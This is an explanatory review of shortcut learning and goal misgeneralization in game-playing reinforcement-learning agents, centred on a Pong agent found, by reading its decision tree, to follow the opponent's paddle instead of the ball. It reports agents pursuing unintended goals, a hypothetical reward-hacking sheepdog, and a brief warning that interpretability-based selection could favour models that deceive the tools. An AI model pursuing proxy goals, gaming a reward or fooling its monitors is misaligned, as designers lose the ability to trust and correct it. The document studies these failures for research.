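# Interpretable policies revealing shortcut strategies and misaligned objectives in game agents

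## Policies, shortcuts and unintended goals

Some game-playing agents score well while relying on the wrong cue or pursuing the wrong goal, and in a few cases researchers discovered this by reading the agent's decision rule. The best-known case is from Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) traced the decisions of an agent that played Pong well and found that it positioned its paddle based on where the opponent's paddle was, largely ignoring the ball.

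### Agents, returns and policies

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (in an Atari game, what the screen shows), chooses an action (a joystick move) and gets a reward, which is a number. In Pong the reward is 1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 the rest of the time. The training algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

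*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. Delfosse and colleagues set it to 0.99. A point in Pong took about 60 steps to play, so at the serve a winning point counts for 0.99⁶⁰, or roughly 0.55.

A policy, written *π*, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. It can fix one action for each situation or give every action a probability. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out this distinction and the other terms used here. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, regardless of how the policy earns it.

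For most Atari agents, the policy is a neural network that takes pixels as input. The input is usually the last four frames, each shrunk to a grey square of 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through layers of learned weights to produce a preference among the joystick moves. Anyone with the file can inspect every weight, but the weights are unlabelled, so a reader cannot tell from them alone which ones relate to the ball or how later layers use its position.

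Importance maps, a common aid, mark the parts of the input that most affect a network's output, but they do not show how the network uses those parts. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that such maps highlight the ball and both paddles in Pong. The agent is using the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball, but a viewer of the map concludes that it attends to everything that matters.

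Computational complexity is another obstacle. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Barceló and colleagues on questions about why a model gave a certain output. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no method can answer these questions in polynomial time for all multilayer networks, but one can for decision trees. This result concerns the worst case, so the questions may still be tractable for a particular network.

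### Shortcuts and wrong goals

A shortcut is a strategy that works in training because a cue correlates with what matters, and fails when the correlation breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many scattered failures under this name and illustrates the idea with a toy problem in which a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted the shape.

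At least three rules would have passed the first test: classifying by shape, classifying by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape. Shape is the intended cue, the feature a designer expects the system to use, only because people think of stars and moons as shapes. A test of any size on fresh data from the same source cannot distinguish the three rules. Atari research long relied on that kind of test. Blüml and colleagues object that training and evaluating an agent in the identical game hides its shortcuts.

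In goal misgeneralization, a related problem, an agent trained with a correct reward keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an agent in the platform game CoinRun ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin it was supposed to collect. They write *R* for the intended objective and *R*′ for the behavioural objective, the reward the agent now appears to optimize.

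To decide whether an *R*′ exists, they compare two explanations of the agent's path through the game, one in which it came from something that optimizes a reward and one in which it came from a mechanism with no aim. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the agent still earns little reward, the policy has misgeneralized. They never define how low the reward must be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

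Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They also attribute goals only from behaviour, so an agent can have a goal in their sense without containing any representation of it. A decision tree, for example, consists only of tests and actions, so a reader can see which cues the policy uses but has to infer the goal from them.

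Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. Pong is a borderline case. The agent took a shortcut, but it is arguable whether "stay level with the opponent's paddle" was also a goal, because once the experimenters hid the opponent, the agent played at the level of random moves and showed no obvious skill at pursuing anything else.

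A hypothetical game helps distinguish goal misgeneralization from two other failures. Suppose an agent steers a sheepdog around a fenced field. The agent earns one point when the sheep enters the pen, and in every training field the pen is beside a windmill. After training, the dog pens the sheep nearly every time.

If we move the pen to the far corner but leave the windmill where it was, the dog drives the sheep around the fences to the windmill, holds it there, and scores zero. This is goal misgeneralization, because the reward was correct and the dog herds as well as before.

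If the pen is back in place and the picture is turned upside down instead, the dog runs into fences and the sheep wanders off. The agent scores zero again, this time because it has lost its skill.

In the last variation, the original field is restored and a new dog is trained with a different reward, one point each time the sheep crosses the threshold of the pen. This dog gets an enormous score by driving the sheep in and out all day. This is reward misspecification, because the reward itself favors something other than what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues gave a precise definition, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* restates: a stand-in reward is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better by the true reward. Here, the stand-in reward ranks the new dog above a dog that pens the sheep once, although the second dog does better by the true reward.

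The score alone does not distinguish these cases. The dog at the windmill and the dog in the fence score equally low, and a high score gives no sign that the reward is faulty. The cases also need different remedies, because a better reward does not help a dog whose reward was already correct.

Shah and colleagues observed two of these failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when its view was flipped vertically. When its partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent competently pursued the wrong goal by following it and accumulated negative reward, which was worse than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by doing nothing or moving at random.

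### Policies a person can read

A decision tree is the simplest interpretable policy. Each internal node tests a condition, such as whether a feature exceeds a threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow. Each leaf specifies an action. A reader can explain a decision by following its path from the top of the tree to a leaf.

Explicit rules only help if a human can understand the features they use. A test on the brightness of pixel 3,412 is explicit, but a human can't interpret it. Most of the work on Atari therefore starts from an object-centric state, which describes the frame as a list of objects and their properties. The standard tool is *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), which gives each object's category, *x* and *y* position, width, height and colour. In Pong, it lists three moving objects, the ball and the two paddles, plus the two scores.

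OCAtari can find objects in the picture by colour, but its faster method reads them from the memory of the emulator, the program that imitates the console. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, which must contain the objects' positions. To find them, the developers had people, random agents and trained agents play while the colour method tracked the objects, then looked for correlations between the tracked positions and each byte. They could also change a byte and watch what moved. Some games needed further decoding, such as Kangaroo, where several bytes together hold the player's position.

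Reading memory is about 50 times faster than filtering colours. It also reached an average F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed and spurious objects) of 94% on seven games, compared with 77% and 31% for two systems that learn to detect objects from the images. The object list leaves out background elements such as walls and mazes. An agent can play Pong without them, but the maze accounts for most of the difficulty in Ms. Pac-Man.

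The newer *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for decoding by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so that the object list comes straight from the game's own code. With either method, the agent is given nearly perfect information about the objects, so a reader can learn from its policy how it uses them, but little about how well an agent would recognize them in pixels.

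With named objects, a policy can take the form of a short program. A programmatic policy is executable code built from conditions, loops and understandable operations. For Pong, with *y* counted from the top of the screen, a bare-bones example would be:

```
if ball.y < player.y:
    action = UP
else:
    action = DOWN
```

Write `opponent.y` in place of `ball.y` and the program follows the shortcut. In a network the same difference would lie somewhere among the weights.

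Real policies are longer, and Kohler and colleagues complain that some methods produce trees with too many rules for anyone to interpret. This is partly because a tree whose tests each use only one number cannot directly check whether the ball is above the paddle, and has to approximate the comparison with a series of thresholds. Kohler and colleagues also allowed tests on the difference between two features. Programs of 64 nodes then matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games, while even large trees without these tests fell far short. Such a difference is already a simple concept, a named quantity that a person understands, such as the vertical distance between player and ball.

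Distillation, one of three main routes to a readable policy, means fitting a simpler policy to imitate the actions of a trained network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced a distillation method called VIPER. The algorithm first fits a decision tree to the actions the network took while playing. When the tree plays, its small mistakes lead it into situations the network never reached, so the algorithm adds the actions the network would have taken there to the data and fits a new tree. After several rounds, it keeps the best tree.

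VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would reduce the expected return more. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) the expected return if the network chooses. The weight of a state is *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), the loss from the worst available action. In Pong, this weight should be small while the ball is far away and large just before it arrives. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played Pong perfectly from object positions. However, the tree and the network are separate policies, so reading the tree helps explain the network only to the extent that the tree imitates it accurately.

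Training the tree directly avoids that gap, but it is hard because changing one test alters which situations the agent gets into later, and no fixed set of examples captures this. Finding the best tree is NP-hard in general, as *SPOT* (2025) explains, so no known method is fast in every case. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents one practical method, SYMPOL, which adjusts the tree with the same gradient-based algorithm commonly used to train networks. Of the works in Saulières's survey that use decision trees, 17 fit the tree to an existing policy and 10 learn it directly.

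The remaining route is to build the agent around named concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck is a layer that passes on information only as named concepts, which the agent then uses to choose an action. One function *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concepts *c*, and a second function *f* turns *c* into the output *y*. Since *f* receives only *c*, it cannot use anything missing from the list. The Pong agent that Delfosse and colleagues inspected has two of these layers, first objects and then relations between objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learned to choose actions from the relations, and VIPER then distilled that network into a tree, so the best-known finding in this area came from combining a bottleneck with distillation.

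Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* that rules for individual joystick moves soon become too complex to read. Their agents use readable rules to choose among skills, such as going up for air in the submarine game Seaquest, but a neural network carries out each skill, so the skills themselves remain opaque.

Pong is evidence that reading a policy can reveal a wrong cue that nobody had suspected, but it is much less clear how often reading would miss one. Shah and colleagues suggest that interpretability could help developers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, but they warn that this selection may favour a model that also deceives the interpretability tools. Blüml and colleagues hold that with black-box agents, altering the game is the only way to expose a shortcut explicitly. A check before deployment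 would have to work when nobody yet knows whether the agent has a fault or what it is. It is still an open question whether reading a policy finds wrong goals reliably enough for that.

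## Why an agent learns to follow a correlated cue

One Pong policy might move its paddle to the height of the ball, and another to the height of the opponent's paddle. If those heights were equal in every frame, both policies would make the same moves throughout the game and earn the same return, so training would not favour the one that follows the ball.

### Equal return, different cues

Policies that follow different cues can behave identically if the cues agree in the states the agent visits, even if they differ elsewhere. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to imitate the same expert, changing only the random seed. They then compared the networks using a model checker, a program that computes every state a policy can reach and how probable it is. Some networks visited exactly the same states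 and took the same actions, but differed in which input features most affected their output. Feature rankings are weaker evidence than a readable rule, but because the behaviour matched exactly, observing these networks play that task could not have distinguished them.

The cue an agent learns to follow can depend on chance. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed. They then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went to the line and others to the gem, and most still navigated competently. The researchers attribute this split to the way agents receive images, as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so either was enough in training, but an agent that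 relied on red could not detect a green line. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line, so the channel explains much of the preference but not all.

Some cues are also easier to learn than others. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was a separate cue. The classifier relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was the better predictor.

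This may apply to agents that play Pong from pixels, since a paddle is bigger than the ball, although the experiment used a classifier, not a game agent. It cannot explain the agent that Delfosse and colleagues inspected, because that agent worked from a list of objects, in which a large object is no easier to find than a small one.

### Cues that disagree in one state in a hundred

Real cues rarely agree perfectly, but a small disagreement may make little difference. Suppose a game has 100 moves, and each earns one point if the agent goes in the correct direction, up or down, and nothing otherwise. The intended cue always indicates the correct direction. A second cue agrees with it on 99 moves and indicates the opposite direction on the other one.

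A policy that follows the intended cue scores 100, and one that follows the second cue scores 99, because the cues disagree in only 1% of states. The training algorithm can learn to prefer the intended cue only from those states. If each update uses 32 states drawn at random, the chance that none of them separates the cues is 0.99³², so about 72% of updates give the algorithm no reason to prefer the intended cue. If the game later changes so that the cues agree only half the time, the second policy's score falls to about 50.

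Suppose the agent misreads the intended cue in 3% of states, perhaps because the object flickers. The policy that follows this cue then scores 97 on average, and the shortcut still scores 99.

An agent that can see both cues does no better by combining them than by following the second cue alone. Its readings of the two cues conflict in 3.94% of states. In 2.97% it has misread the intended cue (0.99 × 0.03), and in 0.97% the second cue is wrong (0.01 × 0.97). The second cue is right in about three out of four conflicts, so the best policy always follows it. The same holds whenever the agent misreads the intended cue more often than the cues truly disagree. In that case, a better training algorithm only makes the agent more likely to learn the shortcut.

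The example assumes that misreadings are random and that the agent sees one frame at a time. An agent that compares several frames could correct some of these misreadings. Still, Delfosse and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in Pong, where the ball flickers and the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

The loss is also small only because every move is worth the same. If the one odd state decided the whole game, following the wrong cue there would cause a large loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a version of the argument that allows for this by counting whole levels. They scale returns between 0 and 1, and let *α* be the share of training levels in which a proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behaviour. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most *α* on average, because it is optimal in all the other levels. If training stops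 once the policy's return is within *ε* of the best return, it can stop at this proxy-pursuing policy whenever *α* ≤ *ε*. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not give its probability.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents can learn to follow a correlated cue even when a fairly large share of training levels break the correlation. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. After standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests, but 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The researchers also tried training on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. These are the levels where pursuing the wrong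 goal greatly reduces the return, and training on them lowered the necessary share in the corner maze to 1% or less.

### Correlations an agent creates by its own behaviour

In these examples, the game's designer determines how often the cues disagree. An agent can also make the cues agree through the way it plays. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. As an agent settles on one way of playing, it sees fewer kinds of state, and it may find correlations among them that do not hold elsewhere in the same environment.

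The main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small gridworld. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it must then reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the matching goal, −1 for the other goal, and −0.1 for each step. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only once. Once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it doesn't need to keep remembering the signal, because its location gives the same information.

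A state representation Φ keeps some of the observed variables and drops the rest. Φ is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to determine the reward and their own next values, for every state and action. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation keeps the initial signal and the current location. Φ is *π*-Markov if this holds in the states that policy *π* visits, for the actions *π* takes there. Location alone meets this weaker condition after the first step of the best policy.

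Policy *π* confounds Φ if, for some state *s*, action *a* and next state *s*′,

*R*(Φ(*s*), *a*) ≠ *R*(do(Φ(*s*)), *a*)  or  Pr(Φ(*s*′) | Φ(*s*), *a*) ≠ Pr(Φ(*s*′) | do(Φ(*s*)), *a*).

The left side of each inequality covers only the states that *π* visits. The do-operator, which comes from the study of causation, sets the kept variables to given values and covers every state with those values, visited or not. An agent that follows the best policy always earns +1 when it reaches the green goal. If we place an agent there by hand, it earns +1 or −1, depending on a signal that the location no longer reveals.

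By the main theorem, *π* must confound any *π*-Markov representation that keeps only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one. The proof is by contradiction. If *π* did not confound the representation, the kept variables would predict the same reward and next state in all states that share their values, including states the policy never visits. The representation would then meet both conditions for being Markov in the whole environment. But this is impossible, because a minimal Markov representation has, by definition, no variable that can be dropped.

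The smaller representation can even include a variable that is irrelevant to the task. If an agent always starts in the same cell and takes the same steps, a clock is enough to identify its position, so it can choose every move based on the time alone.

The theorem shows that dropping a variable can be harmless during training, but not that a network will drop it. To find out, Suau and colleagues trained agents in three gridworlds, with 10 random seeds each, and tested them in versions that forced them off their usual route:

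- In the Frozen T-Maze, a patch of ice pushed the agent from one path to the other.
- In Key2Door, the agent normally picked up a key at one end of a corridor and carried it to a door at the other. In the test it started near the door without the key.
- In Diversion, a road sign sent the agent to a row it normally never entered. The agent could see its row at all times, so the problem does not depend on memory.

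The experiments used two standard algorithms. PPO learns only from games played by the current policy, whereas DQN also learns from a buffer of older experience. With PPO, the return in the altered versions rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to one route, while its training return stayed high. DQN did well in both versions when its buffer held 100,000 steps. In the Frozen T-Maze, its test return also fell when the buffer held only the latest 10,000 steps, which came from a few very similar policies.

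To check that the PPO agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers switched its colour in the agent's record of past observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong effect near the goals, but by 100,000 steps it had an effect only at the start.

Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's choices with random actions made its play more varied, and its test performance in the Frozen T-Maze no longer declined. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

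These agents lacked what Suau and colleagues call out-of-trajectory generalization, the ability to cope with other routes through the same environment. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee by one corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy instead of coffee. It could have taken that route at any time during training. A wet floor would be a different problem, because the robot never encountered one in training.

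### The effect of the advantage function

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) found in the same three gridworlds that the choice of cue can also depend on a detail of the training algorithm. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more or less probable according to a weight, which can be *Q*(*s*, *a*) or the advantage, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). *Q* and *V* are the same expected returns that VIPER uses. With unlimited samples, both weights give the same update, and the usual reason to prefer the advantage is that it is less noisy.

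With limited samples there is another difference. If the agent's representation keeps only Φ(*s*), then *V* is an average over all the states that look alike to it. Let *P* be the probability, among those look-alikes, of being in this exact state and taking this action, and let *Q̃* be the average value of the alternatives. Then

*A* = *Q* − [*P* · *Q* + (1 − *P*) · *Q̃*] = (1 − *P*)(*Q* − *Q̃*).

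The factor 1 − *P* shrinks the weight of common events and leaves rare ones nearly intact. Suau works this out for an agent in Key2Door that knows only its location and is standing beside the door, where moving right opens it if the agent has the key:

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key | Advantage of moving right with key (*Q* = 1) | Advantage of moving right without key (*Q* = 0) |
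|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

When updates are weighted by *Q*, every success makes the agent more likely to move right, and the rare attempt without a key has no effect because its weight is 0. When they are weighted by the advantage, successes soon have almost no effect, while the rare failure has a large one.

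The experimental results were consistent with the algebra. With both PPO and the simpler REINFORCE algorithm, agents that learned from advantages did well in the training and altered versions of all three gridworlds, while agents that learned from *Q* did poorly in the altered versions. Part of the benefit may have come from more varied play, since the agents that learned from advantages kept using several routes in the Frozen T-Maze.

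Most PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the effect, and Suau suspects this is why PPO failed in the earlier study. Larger batches made *Q* work better in Key2Door and Diversion but did little in the Frozen T-Maze. The theorem requires the program to estimate *Q* at least partly from returns the agent obtained, because a network's estimate of *Q* could ignore the same variables as the policy. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

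### Correlations built into the game

Playing the same game with a different strategy can show whether a correlation comes from the agent's behaviour or from the game. If the correlation disappears, the agent's behaviour was producing it; otherwise, it is part of the game. In CoinRun, the correlation between the coin and the end of the level was part of the game, because the experimenters put the coin at the end of every training level.

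A single agent can depend both on correlations that its own behaviour creates and on correlations built into the game. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent for Sonic the Hedgehog that earned reward by moving right. Importance maps highlighted the timer and the background scenery, and an agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer could still reach the same training reward. The timer matches progress only if the agent runs each level in the same way, so that correlation comes from the agent's behaviour. The background's correlation is built into the game, because the scenery scrolls whenever the character moves, whoever is playing.

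Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied a Pong agent that won over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Their importance maps showed it attending to little except its own paddle as the ball approached. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game always unfolded in the same way. If so, the agent relied on a correlation that its own play created. However, their method blurred only the current frame and the agent had a memory, so it may have used earlier frames to locate the ball.

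The game's scripted opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, however the agent plays. Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation above 99% between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. More exploration or a larger buffer would probably do little to break this correlation. The two heights are likely to differ most when the opponent has just missed the ball, and by then the agent has won the point wherever its own paddle is. To separate the cues while the point is still being played, an experimenter has to change how the opponent looks or moves, which means testing the agent on a modified game and not just on different play within the original.

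## Pong: an agent that watches the opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues inspected a Pong agent called a Successive Concept Bottleneck agent, or SCoBot, whose two successive bottlenecks allow it to act only on named quantities. They trained SCoBots on nine Atari games to see whether the agents could keep up with networks that play from pixels, and whether a person could follow their decisions. In Pong, the agent kept up and its decisions could be followed, which revealed that it relied on a cue nobody had reported before, the opponent's paddle.

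### From the screen to a joystick move

A SCoBot's policy is a chain of three functions:

*π*(*s*) = *ρ*(*μ*(*ω*(*s*)))

The state *s* consists of the last few frames. The object detector *ω* turns it into a list of objects, Ω. The relation extractor *μ* turns Ω into a list of relations, Γ, and the action selector *ρ* uses Γ to choose an action.

In these experiments *ω* involved no learning, because Delfosse and colleagues took the object lists from OCAtari. The lists included each object's orientation and its previous position, which the agent needed to tell how the object was moving.

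The relation extractor is not learned either. It applies human-written functions to the objects in the list. These functions include the horizontal, vertical and straight-line distances between two objects, speed, velocity and the name of a colour. The extractor can also pass a property through unchanged, so the action selector may use a paddle's height as well as its distance from another object. The vertical distance between the two paddles is one of the relations unless a person removes it.

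Only *ρ* was learned. It started as a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained with PPO on the game's reward. Delfosse and colleagues then distilled the network into a decision tree. In theory a network of this kind has an exactly equivalent tree, but they chose distillation as a compromise between performance and readability.

In a hypothetical frame, the agent's paddle is 110 pixels from the top of the screen, the opponent's paddle is at 90, and the ball is at 86, having been at 84 one step earlier. The object detector lists these positions. The relation extractor then calculates that the ball is 24 pixels above the agent's paddle and moving down by 2 pixels per step, and that the opponent's paddle is 20 pixels above the agent's. The tree receives these results but not the picture.

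Delfosse and colleagues trained each kind of agent on 20 million frames with three random seeds. They tested the agents every 500,000 frames, kept the best version from each run, and had it play five games on each of four new seeds, for a total of 60 games per kind of agent. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The SCoBots averaged 17.2, and agents with the standard pixel network, also trained with PPO, averaged 16.4. Random play scored −20.7, and the human reference score was 14.6. If random play counts as 0 and the human score as 100, the SCoBots reached 107 and the pixel agents 105, so there was no reason to suspect a fault from either score.

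### One path through the tree

Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's decision in one Pong state, where the deciding test concerned the vertical distance between the two paddles.

A conference poster by Delfosse and colleagues shows this part of the tree in more detail. Several tests compare the vertical distance between ball and player with thresholds of −3, 58, 63 and 72 pixels, and another checks whether the player's height is at most 116. In the last test, the agent moves up if the vertical distance between the opponent and the player is greater than 8.

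In the made-up frame above, the distance between the paddles is 20, and the agent moves up if the earlier tests lead to this point. If the opponent's paddle were lower, at height 107, and the ball stayed where it was, the distance would shrink to 3 and the tree would take the other branch. Moving the ball by a pixel or two would usually make no difference, because the earlier tests only sort its distance into broad bands.

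The poster attributes the upward move on this path to the player's positive distance from the opponent. This is accurate for the last test but omits the earlier tests on the ball. The paper's conclusion is more careful, stating that the agent ignores the ball's position "at least to a certain degree". On this path, the earlier tests roughly locate the ball, and the final choice of move depends on the opponent's paddle.

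The test seems to bring the agent's paddle level with the opponent's, assuming a positive distance means that the opponent is higher on the screen, as the resulting move suggests. Aiming the ball past the opponent would be a legitimate reason to watch it, but the agent would first have to get its paddle to the ball, and only then would the opponent's position matter.

One path through the tree covers only a small region of the game, so it shows that the agent sometimes relies on the opponent's paddle but not how often. This frequency is easy to measure with a tree. One could take a few thousand frames from real games, change only the height of the opponent's paddle in each, run the tree again, and count how often the move changes.

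### Why the opponent's paddle is a good cue

According to Blüml and colleagues, the opponent follows a simple script that moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The paddle's height therefore follows the ball's height with a slight delay.

Delfosse and colleagues measured how good the copy is. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, which gives about 10,000 pairs. They then calculated three correlation coefficients:

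| Coefficient | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | how closely the pairs follow a straight line | 99.6% |
| Spearman | the same, using ranks in place of heights | 99.5% |
| Kendall | how often two moments have the same order on both measures | 96.4% |

The Kendall coefficient is the share of pairs of moments that the ball's height and the opponent's paddle height rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Ignoring ties, 96.4% means that in about 98% of pairs, the opponent's paddle is higher at the moment when the ball is higher.

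With a Pearson correlation of 0.996, predicting the ball's height from the height of the opponent's paddle gives a typical error of √(1 − 0.996²), or about 9%, of the standard deviation of the ball's height. The agent's paddle has a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the same range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, so the typical error is roughly 4 pixels. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that ignored the ball's height and centred its paddle on the predicted height would return most shots.

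An agent that watched only the opponent's paddle would have more trouble winning points. The steep shots that beat the opponent come off the outer three pixels at either end of the agent's paddle, while a ball that hits the middle flies back flat and is easy to return. Such precise control requires better information than the opponent's paddle provides, which may be one reason the tree also contains tests on the ball.

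The correlation could be somewhat lower when a trained agent plays, because its steep shots make the opponent miss more often. The figures also combine all moments of play, while the agent most needs to know the ball's height when the ball is approaching its side. Still, the correlation probably remains high, because the same script controls the opponent. It would not hold against an opponent that plays differently, such as a person who waits in the middle of the court.

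A high correlation explains how the agent can play using the opponent's paddle, but not why it would prefer the paddle to the ball, whose position is also in its list. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the reason is the ball's flickering. This could explain the preference in an agent that sees pixels, but it is less convincing for the SCoBot, because OCAtari can read positions from the emulator's memory, where flicker on the screen need not matter. The agent may have found one of several policies with nearly equal returns, as in the experiments where only the random seed determined which cue an agent learned.

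### Hiding the opponent

If the agent needs the opponent's paddle to place its own, it should play badly when it cannot see that paddle. To test this prediction, which they drew from the tree, Delfosse and colleagues took agents trained on normal Pong and, without further training, had them play a modified game in which the opponent was invisible but played as usual.

The SCoBots and the pixel agents, which had scored 107 and 105, both fell to about 0, the level of random play, and lost nearly every point. An agent trained with DQN failed in the same way. A SCoBot retrained without access to the opponent did well in both the normal and modified versions, which shows that the modified game was still playable.

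The result fits the prediction, but there is another possible explanation. These agents never trained on a screen with only one paddle, and a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar picture whatever cue it uses. Shah and colleagues' agent, for example, got stuck when they flipped its view.

The SCoBot doesn't take the picture as input, but it could have a similar problem. Its tree needs a number for the distance between the paddles, so the program must supply one when the opponent is missing from the object list. Suppose it does this by setting the opponent's height to 0, the top of the screen. The opponent would then always appear to be far above the agent, the last test on the path would always succeed, and the agent would go up whenever it reached that test. This could ruin the play of an agent that used the opponent's paddle in only some situations. Hiding the opponent therefore shows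 that the agents depend on it in some way, but is weaker evidence that they use it to estimate the ball's height.

### Freezing the opponent

A second modified game avoids most of this problem. The opponent stays visible, but after it returns the ball it stands still until the agent has hit the ball back. Both paddles and the ball look the same as before, and the change breaks only the link between the opponent's height and the ball's height when the agent needs it. The opponent also starts chasing the ball later than usual, so the game should, if anything, be easier.

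In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained pixel agents with PPO on 10 million frames of normal Pong, again with three seeds, and then tested them in this game. The agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. In a typical game, that means going from a 21–5 win to a loss of about 21–8.

Two comparisons suggest that the modified game did not cause the agents' drop in score. Agents trained on it from the start reached 18.1, and people who had practised only on normal Pong scored about the same in both versions, with −13.7 in the normal game and −12.2 against the frozen opponent. The human averages came from as few as three players per game, and the players were poor at Pong, so they had little room to get worse. A later study by Blüml and colleagues provides stronger evidence. It had at least eight players per game, and they did better against the frozen opponent than against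 the normal one.

The agents' scores in *HackAtari* did not drop all the way to the −20.1 of random play. The shortcut itself could explain the difference. When the opponent hits the ball, its paddle is at the ball's height and then stays there. An agent that lines up with the paddle would be in the right place for a flat shot but would miss a steep one. The agents may also have partly used the ball, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

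Blüml and colleagues repeated the test with agents from several other training algorithms. Each score summarises 30 games and is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results:

| Agent | Input | Training frames | Normal Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | pixels | 200 million | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | pixels | 200 million | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | pixels | 200 million | 19 | −18 |
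| C51 | pixels | 200 million | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | pixels | 200 million | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | pixels | 200 million | 9 | 6 |
| PPO | object masks | 40 million | 18 | 12 |
| PPO | binary masks | 40 million | 19 | 12 |

The DQN variants M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 all failed in much the same way. So did PPO, although its agents had trained on 20 times as many frames as the agents in *HackAtari*. More training on normal Pong evidently did not fix the problem, as one would expect if normal Pong almost never penalises the shortcut.

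Three of the agents kept winning. The score of IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the game at once, fell only from 9 to 6, and the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap. Blüml and colleagues guess, without having tested it, that IMPALA's data collection and smoother updates may help. IMPALA was also one of the weakest agents in normal Pong.

The two agents with masks are more surprising. They learned with PPO from images that showed the objects without the background, and they played normal Pong as well as the PPO agent that saw the full screen. Against the frozen opponent, they still scored 12. Pong has hardly any background to remove, so it isn't obvious why the masks made such a difference. But an agent can evidently master normal Pong with PPO without relying so heavily on the opponent's movements.

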